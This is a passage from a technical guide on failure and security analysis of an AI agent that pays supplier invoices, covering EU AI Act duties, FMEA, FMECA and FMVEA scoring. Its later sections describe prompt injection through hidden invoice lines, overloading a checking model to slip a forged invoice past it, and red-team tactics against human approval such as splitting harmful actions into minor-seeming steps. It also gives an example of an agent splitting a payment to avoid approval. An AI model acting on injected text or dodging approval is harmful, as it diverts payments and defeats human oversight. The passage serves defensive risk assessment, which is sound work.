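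Article 15 covers accidental faults and deliberate attacks in separate paragraphs. The fourth paragraph requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and suggests redundancy, such as backups. The fifth requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter the system's use, outputs or performance, for example by tampering with training data or crafting inputs that cause model errors. A badly scanned CV therefore falls under the fourth paragraph and a hidden instruction under the fifth, although the Act does not mention prompt injection. A recruiter who deliberately misleads the company's own model may not be an "unauthorised third party", but Article 9 would still cover that behaviour if it is reasonably foreseeable misuse.

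Article 9 never mentions attacks, but a recital in the 2026 amendment, European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), suggests that its risk management process covers them. The recital lists poor robustness and "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" together as AI-specific risks, and says that companies may assess such risks within their existing risk management systems. Recitals guide interpretation and do not create duties, but this one makes it difficult to argue that the Act leaves attacks to Article 15 alone.

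The amendment also makes it easier to use separate evidence for cybersecurity. Under a new paragraph in Article 42, a high-risk system counts as complying with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, and meets the relevant conditions of that Act. The provider can therefore prove cybersecurity compliance in another file, but that file does not cover accidental errors, and the provider must still carry out the process in Article 9.

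### Dates and harmonised standards

These duties do not apply yet. The general date of application was 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas, such as the CV reader, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components and regulated products.

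A system already on the market before the date that applies to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Even without such a change, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A provider who replaces the underlying language model may well have changed the design significantly.

Under the amendment, Articles 9 and 15 no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where other product laws already give equal protection, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 need not apply as well.

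The Act states its requirements in general terms. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, harmonised standards are meant to translate these into technical specifications that help providers demonstrate compliance. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a provider who follows it is presumed to conform to the requirements it covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider who takes another approach has to do more to prove compliance.

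Only one of the standards discussed here has reached that stage. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286, on quality management, on 19 October 2026. The standards most relevant to faults and attacks are drafts, and they repeat the division between Articles 9 and 15:

| Draft | Subject | State in 2026 |
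|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | One risk management process for health, safety and fundamental rights | German public enquiry from 11 September to 11 November |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of AI systems | Submitted for enquiry on 7 May |

StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* describes a process in which providers identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and monitor whether the controls work. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the acceptable levels. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body, shows that a different working group is responsible for prEN 18282. That draft covers hostile inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in models, with criteria for deciding whether a safeguard achieves its goal. A provider that uses both drafts will have to connect them in its own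 risk management.

The drafts may also become standards with known defects. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the European standards bodies may skip the final vote if the enquiry is positive, and defer comments from the enquiry to the next version. They call this an exceptional and temporary measure. It gets standards to providers sooner, but an assessor should look up the objections to a first version before relying on it.

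### What an assessor must be able to show

The AI Act permits either an integrated model or linked analyses with separate evidence for errors and attacks. Two analyses that never exchange results would be hard to reconcile with Article 9, since the provider could not show that it had considered how its measures interact. Putting everything in one table does not guarantee compliance, because a single overall error rate would not show that the CV reader meets both paragraphs of Article 15. Anyone who claims to conform to IEC 61508 would breach it by leaving attacks out of the hazard analysis.

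Once the high-risk rules apply, an assessor of the CV reader should be able to produce a record of one continuing risk process, the criteria for acceptable risk, and separate results for bad scans and hidden instructions. The assessor also needs a record of how safeguards against one affect the other. Working through IEC TR 63069 or the NIST framework can help produce this material but does not replace any of it.

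Articles 9 and 15 do not bind the invoice company, assuming that it uses the agent only to pay suppliers. If it operates in the EU, however, the Act requires it to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. It could also choose to keep the records that Article 9 would call for. For example, it could record the accounts manager's objection to the faint-text filter and the decision to send invoices with faint text to a clerk, to document how a safeguard against thieves affected honest suppliers.

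## Carrying out a failure mode and effects analysis of an AI system

In the linked analyses that suit the invoice company, the accounts manager studies the accidental faults. A common method for this is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which the analyst lists the ways each function of a system can fail and works out what would follow. A failure mode is the way something fails, as distinct from the cause and the effect. For example, the agent's e-mail search might return nothing when it should have found a message. An overloaded mail server might be the cause of this failure, and a payment to the wrong account might be the effect.

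The US armed forces published a procedure for failure mode and effects analysis in 1949. A later version, the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), covers military equipment and excludes software. The department cancelled it in 1998, but engineers still use it. The third edition of the international standard IEC 60812, *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), covers hardware, software and processes that include human action, in any combination. That suits the invoice agent, where a clerk, a database and two language models can all misdirect a payment. The standard gives no specific guidance on safety, so the company has to decide what counts as harm.

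The analyst sets the system's boundary, divides the system into functions, lists how each function can fail and traces the effects. The analyst then finds the causes and existing controls, rates each failure, acts on the worst ones and rates those again.

### Boundary, functions and failure modes

The boundary determines which failures belong in the analysis. For the invoice agent, it could run from when a supplier's message arrives to when the payment order is sent to the bank. The analysis should include the vendor record and the clerks who update it, because a neglected record can misdirect a payment. It can exclude the bank's computers.

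The analyst also has to define failure. A payment order that names an account the supplier doesn't own is clearly a failure, but a case where the agent stops and asks a clerk for help is harder to classify. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would count this as a success if the agent has noticed that it lacks support for a conclusion, and would count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure. The company could reasonably adopt both rules, since an agent that pays the right account for a bad reason may later pay the wrong one.

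The two main ways to divide up a system are to list its physical parts, which the Department of Defense calls the hardware approach, and to list what it has to do, which is the functional approach. Nobody can break a language model into parts with known failure modes, so the functional approach is the practical choice. The invoice agent has to read the invoice, look up the vendor record, search the supplier's e-mails, choose an account, check the payment and send the order.

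For each function, the analyst needs to identify the specific ways it could fail. The 1980 procedure has a checklist of typical failures that was written with machinery in mind but works surprisingly well for the e-mail search. The search could run too early, before the morning's messages have arrived. It could fail to run, work only intermittently, or repeat without stopping. It could return nothing, or only some of the relevant messages. The checklist ends with failures specific to the system, which here could include returning a notice from another supplier with a similar name.

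Published lists of AI failures can suggest more failure modes. Vinay describes models calling tools that don't exist or calling real tools with invalid values. A tool can also fail after a correct call, for instance because its data format has changed or the model has exceeded a request limit. But these lists often mix failure modes with causes. Vinay lists an ambiguous prompt as a failure mode, but in FMEA terms it is a cause. The failure mode might be that the agent applies the wrong payment rule. Separating them is useful because one failure mode can have many causes, including malicious ones.

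### Effects, causes and controls

The analyst traces the effects of each failure mode on the function itself, the next level up and the whole system. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a car industry example about the motor that raises a window. The small plastic part that holds the motor's brushes bends, so the switching mechanism intermittently connects the wrong coils and the motor turns too slowly and too weakly. The bent part is the cause, the wrong connection is the failure mode, and the weak motor is the effect. If the analyst were studying the whole door, the weak motor would be a failure mode.

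The misread digit in the invoice agent works the same way. The local effect is a wrong account number in the extracted text. At the next level, the agent writes a payment order with that number, and the final effect is that a stranger receives the money. But this happens only if the supplier really has changed banks and sent a notice. Otherwise the agent pays the account in the vendor record and the misreading does no harm. The 1980 worksheet has a column for the operating mode in which a failure occurs, and the accounts manager should record this condition there.

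An analyst can work up from the parts or down from the whole system. According to Younus and colleagues, IEC 60812 describes the first approach, while the car industry's handbook, from the trade groups AIAG and VDA, recommends the second. They argue that working upwards can lead to expensive redesigns if it reveals problems late. For the invoice agent, the company already knows it wants to prevent payments to the wrong account, so it makes sense to start with such a payment and ask which functions could cause it.

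For each failure mode, the analyst then records the probable causes, any existing way to detect the failure, and anything that would limit the damage. Causes are easy to misidentify in AI systems. Vinay warns that engineers may blame the model's logic when a tool has failed, or blame an outside tool when the model called it incorrectly. Some failures on Vinay's list begin with cost-cutting, such as a switch to a cheaper model that makes more errors without setting off an alarm. The accounts manager needs the agent's logs because the payment order alone won't show whether the search failed or the model ignored its result.

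### Five accidental failures of the invoice agent

The analyst usually rates each row with three scores from 1 to 10. Severity, S, is how bad the effect would be. Occurrence, O, is how often the failure is likely to happen. Detection, D, is how likely the failure is to escape notice, so a high score is bad. The risk priority number, or RPN, is their product:

RPN = S × O × D

The risk priority number is the product of the severity, occurrence and detection scores, and can range from 1 to 1,000. The scores mean little until the company has written down what they stand for. For example, the company might give a severity of 5 to a wrong payment of up to $10,000 if it can identify the recipient, and 7 if it can't. An occurrence score of 4 could mean that the failure happens about once a year, and 6 that it happens once or twice a month. A detection score of 2 could mean that the company nearly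 always catches the failure before the money leaves, and 9 that it almost never does.

The worksheet below lists only accidental causes. Its scores are invented, but the occurrence score for the old account is based on an assumed 20 invoices a year that show a change missing from the vendor record.

| Function | Failure mode | Accidental cause | Final effect | Existing control | S | O | D | RPN |
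|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice | One digit of a new account number is wrong | Smudged scan | A stranger receives the payment | Second model, which sees only the extracted text | 7 | 3 | 9 | 189 |
| Look up vendor record | Record shows an old account | Clerk forgot to enter a change | The old account's owner receives the payment | E-mail search, which misses changes made by phone | 5 | 6 | 8 | 240 |
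| Search e-mails | Search misses a genuine notice | Mail server times out and the agent assumes that there is no notice | The old account's owner receives the payment | Error log, which a clerk reads the next day | 5 | 5 | 8 | 200 |
| Choose account | Agent uses another supplier's account | Earlier text drops out of the context during a long batch | The wrong supplier receives the payment | Second model compares the order with the invoice text | 5 | 4 | 4 | 80 |
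| Check payment | No answer, and the software sends the order anyway | Second model is unavailable | None, if the order is correct | Outage alarm, which nobody watches at night | 2 | 6 | 5 | 60 |

The old account ranks highest, followed by the failed search and the misread digit. The company could address all three with one rule: if the invoice and the vendor record disagree, the payment is held until a clerk has phoned the supplier and read the account number back. The call would not change the occurrence or severity scores, because clerks will still forget to update records and an error that gets through will cost just as much. But it might lower each detection score to 2, which would reduce the numbers to 60 for the old account, 50 for the failed search and 42 for the misread digit.

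The mixed-up supplier would now have the highest number, at 80, although its score has not changed. The phone call would not catch that error, because the invoice and the vendor record agree and the agent has used the wrong line. The company could have the agent start a fresh context for each invoice, which should make the error rarer. The accounts manager also has to add a row for the phone call itself, since a clerk could mishear a digit. The new scores are only forecasts until the company has tried the calls and counted how many errors they catch.

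The 1980 procedure requires engineers to carry out each recommended action or document why they have not. Its foreword says that the greatest criticism of the method was probably its limited use in improving designs, mainly because engineers did the analysis too late and in isolation. Forty-five years later, Younus and colleagues similarly report that companies often treat FMEA as a compliance exercise. The invoice company should therefore fill in its worksheet before the agent pays its first invoice. Under Pan and colleagues' approach, the company would also document any change to the model, prompt or tools and retest whatever the change affects, because earlier evidence may no longer be valid.

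### Why the ranking can mislead

Multiplying the scores can put a minor failure above a severe one. Suppose a software fault could change the account numbers of every supplier at once. It would be very severe, but it is unlikely and fairly easy to notice, so the team scores it 9, 2 and 3. Another fault makes some payments a few days late, and the team scores it 4, 4 and 4. The products are 54 and 64, so the late payments rank higher.

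9 × 2 × 3 = 54

4 × 4 × 4 = 64

A company that worked down the list would fix the late payments first. If it fixed only faults with numbers above 60, it would not fix the far more severe one.

It is a mistake to treat the scores as measurements, as multiplying them does. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, and the step from 4 to 5 may be much smaller than the step from 8 to 9.

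IEC's 2018 edition added alternative ways to calculate risk priority numbers and a matrix method. In 2019, the AIAG and VDA handbook replaced the number with Action Priority. The team still scores severity, occurrence and detection, but looks up the combination in a table that gives a high, medium or low priority for further action. The table gives the most weight to severity, then to occurrence and then to detection. The team doesn't need to multiply the scores, because the people who drew up the table have already judged how to trade one score against another.

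Under Action Priority, a severe failure may not get a high priority if the team believes it is rare and easy to catch. The invoice company could add its own rule, for example that the finance director must review every row with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the other scores.

Both methods also depend on people agreeing about the scores. Younus and colleagues call FMEA prone to subjectivity and analyst bias because teams often identify failure modes and causes by brainstorming. This judgment is qualitative and includes no estimate of how far two teams' scores are likely to differ. Small differences have large effects. Lowering each score for the misread digit by one point would give an RPN of 6 × 2 × 8 = 96, while raising each by one point would give 8 × 4 × 10 = 320. In the example of the software fault and the late payments, raising the severe fault's occurrence score from 2 to 3 would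 bring its RPN to 81 and reverse the ranking.

The company can measure the disagreement by asking the accounts manager and a colleague to score the rows separately before they discuss them. If their scores differ by more than a point or two, they should find out why. One may be thinking of the average invoice and the other of the worst, in which case the written scale needs revising. They should record the range as well as the final score, so that a later reader can see which rankings depend on one person's opinion.

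### Criticality numbers

Engineers who have failure rates can replace the occurrence score with a calculation. FMEA then becomes FMECA, failure modes, effects and criticality analysis. In the Department of Defense's version, the criticality number of a failure mode is:

Cm = β × α × λp × t

Here λp is the rate at which the part fails, and t is the operating time in hours or the number of operating cycles. The failure mode ratio, α, is the fraction of the part's failures that take this form. If the analyst has listed all of a part's failure modes, their α values add up to 1. β is the probability that the failure mode, once it has occurred, will lead to the loss in question. Analysts choose β by judgment: 1 for an actual loss, between 0.1 and 1 for a probable loss, up to 0.1 for a possible loss, and 0 for no effect.

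Suppose the scanner in the company's post room fails once in 10,000 hours on average and runs for 2,000 hours a year. In 30% of its failures it blurs the digits instead of stopping, and the accounts manager thinks a blur has a 10% chance of sending a payment to the wrong account. Then Cm = 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.0001 × 2,000 = 0.006 wrong payments a year, or one in about 170 years.

PTC's *Failure Mode Criticality*, a help page for reliability software, also defines an item criticality number, Cr, which is the sum of Cm over all of a part's failure modes that lead to the same severity of loss. The 1980 procedure has four severity categories, from catastrophic, where a failure may cause death or the loss of a whole weapon system, to minor, where it causes only unscheduled repairs.

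The criticality number does not include severity, so an analyst cannot use it to compare a catastrophic failure with a minor one. The engineering software company DSI therefore considers it a poor basis for a single list of the most critical failures. The alternative in the 1980 procedure is a matrix that plots severity against probability.

If no failure rates are available, the analyst can choose one of five probability levels, but these are easy to misread. "Frequent" means that a failure mode accounts for more than 20% of the part's total probability of failure during its operating time, so even a part that almost never fails can have a frequent failure mode.

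For the language model, the accounts manager could treat each invoice as one operating cycle and count misreadings per invoice. Pan and colleagues stress that a count of incidents can be turned into a rate only if someone has also recorded how much the system was used. Five misreadings in 500 invoices require a very different response from five in 50,000. Even a carefully measured rate applies only to that version of the model and that mix of invoices, whereas a scanner's failure rate may stay useful for years. Younus and colleagues note that for new technology with no failure history, even the list of failure modes and causes is partly speculation.

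### FMEA for AI systems

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) includes FMEA among the established methods that developers could adapt to advanced AI. It also argues that measurements of a model's capabilities are inputs to a risk analysis and cannot replace one. For example, a high score for reading invoices does not show whether an outdated vendor record will cause a payment to go to the wrong account.

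Pan and colleagues have adapted FMEA in more detail. Their AI-FMEA sorts failures into four levels, which the invoice agent can illustrate:

| Level | What fails | Example in the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The model, data, software or tools | The model misreads a digit |
| 2. Operational loop | The agent's sequence of checks and actions | The agent pays without finishing the e-mail search |
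| 3. Agentic conduct | The agent's compliance with limits on what it may do | The agent splits a $15,000 invoice to avoid human approval |
| 4. Network and governance | The links between several agents, or their oversight | The second model receives too little information to check the first |

The levels can overlap. An agent that skips the e-mail search and then splits the payment has failed at levels 2 and 3 in the same task. The scheme is mostly useful as a reminder to look beyond the model, since someone who tests only how well the model reads scans would miss three of the four examples.

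A second table in AI-FMEA lists failure modes with their typical causes, warning signs and controls. For a failing tool, the causes include timeouts and changes to the tool's interface. The signs are a sudden rise in tool errors and unusually long runs, and one control is a circuit breaker, which stops the agent from calling a tool that keeps failing. The accounts manager could copy much of this into the row for the e-mail search. Other entries need sorting first. For example, the table lists "distribution drift" as a failure mode, but it is a cause of errors, since it means that the inputs have changed since the developers built the model.

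The table has no scores for severity, occurrence or detection, so engineers cannot use it to rank failure modes. Pan and colleagues describe their paper as a perspective, and its three case studies illustrate statistical models rather than test the table. The cases use road tests of self-driving cars in California, a laboratory test of a classifier and a simulation of how errors spread through a perception system. They do not show whether engineers find more failures with AI-FMEA than with an ordinary worksheet.

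In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) use ideas from FMEA at a later stage, to sort the alerts that monitoring software raises about a running agent. They gave an agent 120 synthetic bundles of audit documents, including invoices, purchase orders and bank statements, and planted one error in each of 100 bundles. They also ran a clean version of each of those 100, for 220 runs in all. They knew the agent was unfinished. It treated every document as an invoice, and the stage meant to compare documents received nothing to compare.

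The monitors produced 10,453 findings, which Boston and colleagues rated on a four-level military severity scale. None reached the highest level. People had to examine only the 243 findings rated "critical", the second-highest level, and the software tracked the rest. This reduced the number of findings for people to examine 43-fold.

The reduction is less impressive because 220 of the 243 findings came from a quirk of the simulator, which counted hidden computer files as missing documents. All findings from the same monitor also had the same severity, which the designers had suggested in advance, so the experiment did not test whether anyone could rate individual failures correctly. The full method also uses probability and exposure (how widely a failure spreads), but the experiment used only severity.

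More importantly, the monitors could not distinguish the runs with planted errors from the clean ones. Boston and colleagues explain that defects in how the system was put together hid everything else. They do not claim results from live use. The monitoring did expose the agent's habit of reading every document as an invoice, which engineers would need to fix before looking for subtler errors. For the same reason, the invoice company should check that the e-mail search covers every relevant mailbox before scoring how well the model interprets the results.

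Process FMEA, which manufacturers use to find problems in the steps of production, also has a version for machine learning. Boston and colleagues cite an application of it to training pipelines, the steps that turn data into a finished model. One row might cover a worker who copies some account numbers incorrectly while labeling training examples. A template for such an analysis could help the model's developer avoid forgetting a step. It would be less useful to the invoice company, which buys its model ready-made and cannot inspect most of those steps. A completed template does not show that the analysis is sound, so an assessor would still want to know whether the analysis predicted failures that later testing found.

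### One failure at a time

In an FMEA, analysts normally treat each failure as the only one in the system. This keeps the work manageable, but it can make a dangerous weakness look harmless. In the worksheet, losing the second model has a severity of only 2, because analysts assume that the order it fails to check is correct. The supplier mix-up has a detection score of only 4, because they assume that the second model is running. But if both failures happen on the same night, the payment goes to the wrong supplier.

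The Department of Defense anticipated part of this problem. Its procedure requires the analyst to consider what a second failure would do if an operator cannot detect the first. Where there is a safety device or a backup, the analyst must also consider the failures that would make it necessary. A careful analyst would therefore notice that the second model exists partly to catch cases where suppliers are mixed up, and would add a row for both failures occurring together.

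Some accidents have no obvious failed part to start from. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Each step looks normal on its own, but the technician does the wrong thing. Younus and colleagues likewise report that FMEA often misses unexpected interactions between components.

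Adding rows for combinations soon becomes impractical. Five failure modes make 10 pairs, but 50 make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, most of which would never send money to the wrong account. Fault trees reduce the work because analysts start from the loss and trace back to only the combinations that could cause it.

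## Adding attacks to the failure analysis

All five rows of the accounts manager's worksheet begin with an accident. To study how accidents and attacks combine, the company first needs to add attacks to the worksheet in a form that matches the existing rows. Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, called failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA).

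### From vulnerability to effect

FMVEA keeps the cause, mode and effect of an ordinary FMEA and adds a matching chain for attacks. In that chain, a vulnerability replaces the failure cause. In the invoice agent, one vulnerability is that the language model may treat a sentence in an invoice as an instruction. This does no harm until somebody exploits it, so the analyst also names a threat agent, such as a thief or a disgruntled employee. The threat agent corresponds most closely to the random event that makes a part fail in an accident, but unlike that event, it has a motive and a target. The threat mode is how security fails, and the threat effect is the consequence for the system.

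Chockalingam and colleagues describe the procedure in eight steps. The analyst lists the components, picks one, identifies its failure modes and threat modes, traces their effects and rates the severity. The analyst looks for failure causes, vulnerabilities and threat agents only after rating the severity. The last two steps are to estimate the probability of the failure or attack and multiply it by the severity.

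Identifying causes late in the analysis suits a system whose attackers keep changing their methods. The security tester can assess the harm from a payment order containing a thief's bank details before knowing how the thief would insert them. If someone later invents a new way to hide text, the tester can add it as a cause without reassessing the effect.

Schmittner and colleagues' table of threat agents lists unintentional errors and omissions among the aims of insiders, alongside revenge and monetary gain. This would make the clerk who forgot to enter a supplier's new bank details a threat agent. The clerk's lapse already has a row among the accidents, so the company should count it only there.

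### Six kinds of threat

To find threat modes, Schmittner and colleagues use STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft developed. Its letters stand for six kinds of threat, and the analyst considers whether each could affect the component:

| Threat mode | Property it violates | Example in the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing identity | Authenticity | A thief announces a new bank from a supplier's hijacked mailbox |
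| Tampering with data | Integrity | Somebody edits an account number in the vendor record |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An employee changes an account and deletes the log entry |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A message gets the agent to reveal its $10,000 limit |
| Denial of service | Availability | Hundreds of enormous documents overload the second model |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A hidden line lets a stranger decide which account the agent pays |

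Schmittner and colleagues match elevation of privilege with authenticity. The table instead uses authorization, as Mauri and Damiani do in *STRIDE-AI*, their version of the checklist for machine learning. Authorization fits better here because the thief can send invoices openly but has no right to change bank details.

STRIDE has no letter for prompt injection. The hidden line could count as tampering, because it alters what the agent takes to be true, or as elevation of privilege. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) compares a related attack, in which a crafted input makes a model give a wrong answer, to remote elevation of privilege, because the attacker now controls the model. The choice of letter matters less than listing the attack in exactly one row.

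Some of the six threats do not, by themselves, send money to the wrong account. For example, deleting a log entry only hides who changed the account, and a stranger who learns the $10,000 limit has not yet stolen anything.

### A score from 4 to 12

FMVEA's attack probability is the sum of four ratings, each from 1 to 3:

Attack probability = motivation + capability + reachability + unusualness

The motivation and capability ratings describe the attacker, while reachability and unusualness describe the system. Motivation is 1 if the system is a target of opportunity and 3 if it is the attacker's main target. Capability covers knowledge, money and other resources. Reachability is 1 for a system with no network connection, 2 for one on a private network and 3 for one on a public network. Unusualness is scored in reverse, with 3 for a standard system and 1 for a restricted one, on the theory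 that attackers know less about rare equipment.

The total can range from 4 to 12. It is a sum of ratings, not a mathematical probability, so an attack that scores 12 is not necessarily three times as likely as one that scores 4. Schmittner and colleagues took the idea of adding ratings from DREAD, a scheme that scores threats on factors such as potential damage and ease of discovery. Mauri and Damiani report that security engineers no longer recommend relying on DREAD alone, because its ratings are subjective and can give inconsistent results.

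### The engine test stand

Schmittner and colleagues try the method on an engine test stand in a factory. Measuring devices take readings from an engine and send them to an operator's panel through an internal connection. The devices also report their own condition to a remote maintenance system over a mobile phone network. Schmittner and colleagues list 13 functions, match each to the equipment that performs it, and work through one threat mode, in which an attacker poses as a measuring device.

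The mobile link scores 3 for reachability, because anyone can pick up a radio signal, and 2 for unusualness, because its parts are commercially available, which makes 5. The internal connection scores 2 on each, which makes 4. Schmittner and colleagues consider two attackers. An insider scores 3 for high motivation and 1 for little technical skill, a total of 4. A hacker scores 1 for a passing interest in the stand and 2 for moderate skill, a total of 3. An attack on the mobile link therefore scores 5 + 4 = 9 for the insider and 5 + 3 = 8 for the hacker.

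| What the attacker does | Link | Severity | Insider | Hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends false measurements | Internal | Critical | 8 | 7 |
| Sends false reports of the device's condition | Mobile | Marginal | 9 | 8 |
| Captures login details | Mobile | Insignificant | 9 | 8 |
| Intercepts changes to the configuration | Internal | Catastrophic | 8 | 7 |

The last attack is catastrophic because the stand tilts the engine to test its lubrication in bends. If one measuring device missed a change and ran a different cycle at that moment, it could destroy both the engine and the stand.

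The example does not include the multiplication. If an analyst numbered the severities from 1 (insignificant) to 4 (catastrophic), the insider's risk numbers would be 24, 18, 9 and 32, from the top of the table to the bottom. They rank in the same order as the severities because the difference between 8 and 9 barely affects the result.

The insider's higher score on the mobile link is also hard to believe. An attacker needs to set up a fake base station to intercept that link. The method adds the ratings, so strong motivation can make up for a lack of skill in the score, but someone who can't operate a base station will fail however motivated they are. An insider's real advantage is physical access to the equipment, but the example gives both attackers the same reachability.

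Schmittner and colleagues acknowledge that the scores rest on assumptions about how often attacks happen, and that nobody has calibrated them against failure rates. An attack with a score of 8 therefore can't be compared with a part that fails once in 10,000 hours. As an example of the data they would need, they cite an experiment by the security company Trend Micro, which put three decoy industrial systems online and recorded 39 attacks in 28 days. They would use such figures only as a rough guide to the size of the threat. They also note that the attacker ratings work only for people, not for viruses that spread by themselves.

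Like other forms of FMEA, FMVEA considers one cause at a time and may miss attacks with several stages. In the test stand analysis, for example, capturing login details is rated "insignificant" because it does no immediate damage, although Schmittner and colleagues note that an attacker could use the details as a first step. An engineer who worked down the table by severity would deal with that row last. Schmittner and colleagues suggest supplementing FMVEA with fault trees and attack trees.

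### Scoring the invoice agent

The security tester can score the thief who uses the hidden line in the same way. Motivation is 3 because the thief wants the company's payments, and capability is perhaps 2. Reachability is 3 because anyone can e-mail an invoice. Unusualness is also 3, assuming the company uses ordinary e-mail and a widely sold language model. The total is 11 out of 12.

Any attacker would score at least 8 against this agent, because reachability and unusualness contribute 6 and the remaining factors add at least 2. An amateur who sends the same hidden line to thousands of companies, with no particular interest in this one, would score 8.

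Suppose the company starts phoning suppliers to confirm changed accounts. The thief is as motivated and skilled as before, and anyone can still send an invoice, so the score remains 11. If the company instead made suppliers log in to a private website to submit invoices, reachability might fall to 2 and the score to 10. By this measure the website is the better safeguard, although phoning suppliers would probably prevent more thefts.

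Schmittner and colleagues define attack probability as the chance that an attacker will achieve the effect, but none of their ratings measures how well the system resists attack. The score can still distinguish very different systems, such as this agent and one that reads only invoices typed in by staff, but it is nearly useless for choosing between two designs that read public e-mail.

The tester also has to keep the result separate from the accounts manager's numbers. With a severity of 7, the hidden line has a risk number of 7 × 11 = 77, while the misread digit had a risk priority number of 189, which is larger partly because it includes a third score, for detection. Sorting the two together would rank the misread digit far above the hidden line without good reason.

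### One failure mode with two causes

The accounts manager originally described the misreading as "one digit of a new account number is wrong". That wording fits only the accident. If the failure mode is instead that the payment order names an account the supplier doesn't own, it covers both the smudged scan and the hidden line. The outage of the second model can have two causes in the same way:

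| Failure mode | Cause | Final effect | S | Likelihood | Existing control | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order names an account the supplier doesn't own | Accident: smudged scan | A stranger receives the payment | 7 | Occurrence 3 | Second model, which sees only the extracted text | 9 |
| Same | Attack: hidden line in a forged invoice | A stranger receives the payment | 7 | Attack score 11 | Second model, which may follow the same line | 10 |
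| Second model gives no answer and the software sends the order anyway | Accident: outage | None, if the order is correct | 2 | Occurrence 6 | Alarm, which nobody watches at night | 5 |
| Same | Attack: enormous documents, then a forged invoice | A stranger receives the payment | 7 | Attack score 11 | Same alarm | 10 |

The rows for the wrong account have the same failure mode, effect and severity, but different causes and likelihoods. The two likelihoods are on different scales, so the table labels each one. The tester scores detection of each attack as 10, the worst possible score, until tests justify a lower one.

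The team can't assume that an outage has the same effect whatever its cause. An accidental outage rarely coincides with a bad order, but a thief would cause an outage to get a forged invoice through, so the severity rises from 2 to 7 when the outage is deliberate.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, separates the same things when labelling records of what AI agents did. Each unsafe record gets one main label for where the risk came from, one for how the agent failed and one for the harm. The paper argues that a single flat list would confuse the three. But if an accidental outage let a forged invoice through, one main label for the source of risk could cover only the outage or the forgery, so the invoice company should allow a row to name two causes.

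### Why detection needs separate scores

Smudges don't change in response to a new control, so the company can test the control on last year's bad scans and expect a similar result next month, as long as suppliers keep sending similar scans. But a thief writes the hidden line to get past whatever control is there. If the company starts deleting white text, the thief can put the line in ordinary black type among the payment terms.

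Suppose a filter misses 5% of the hidden instructions in a test. If a thief sends 14 differently worded invoices and each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one does is:

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

The thief has about an even chance of success even if they learn nothing from the failures. That chance would be lower if the company blocked the sender after the first few attempts, and higher if the thief worked out what the filter looks for. Marshall and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to rehearse offline when a trick that works on one model also works on another. The company would then see no failed attempts before the successful one.

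An attacker can also target the people who oversee a system. Marshall and colleagues describe floods of false alarms meant to overwhelm whoever monitors it. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports on a year of work by the company's red team, a group authorized to attack systems to find their weaknesses. The red team exploited weaknesses in human approval more consistently than any other kind of failure. It wore people down with too many requests, influenced whether the agent asked for approval, and split a harmful action into steps that each seemed too minor to review.

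The phone call therefore needs two detection scores, one for accidents and one for attacks. It might lower the score for misread digits from 9 to 2, but its value against a thief depends on what triggers it. If the language model decides when to call, a thief could add a hidden line stating that a clerk has already phoned. Ordinary software could instead compare the account on the order with the one in the vendor record and hold the payment whenever they differ. Microsoft recommends fixed triggers of this kind. It also recommends building the approval request from the action itself, so that the clerk sees the new account number instead of the agent's description of a "routine payment".

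Accidental and fraudulent payments are also discovered differently. When a misread digit sends money to a stranger, the supplier is still owed that money and will ask for it. If a thief has invented the debt, no supplier is expecting payment, and the company may not notice the loss until it reconciles its accounts.

Armato and colleagues take a different approach, in which a safeguard for one discipline can improve the scores of the other. They correct the detection score as follows, then round it down and keep it between 1 and 10:

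Corrected D = D − D × (sum of the correlation factors)

Each correlation factor runs from −1, for a safeguard that makes detection worse, to 1, for one that improves it as much as possible. For example, a detection score of 9 and a single factor of 0.7 give 9 − (0.7 × 9) = 2.7, which is rounded down to 2. The paper's example is a memory register that stores calibration settings in a car's sensor chip. A lock meant to keep attackers from changing the settings also guards against accidental changes, so it lowers the detection scores for two accidental failures.

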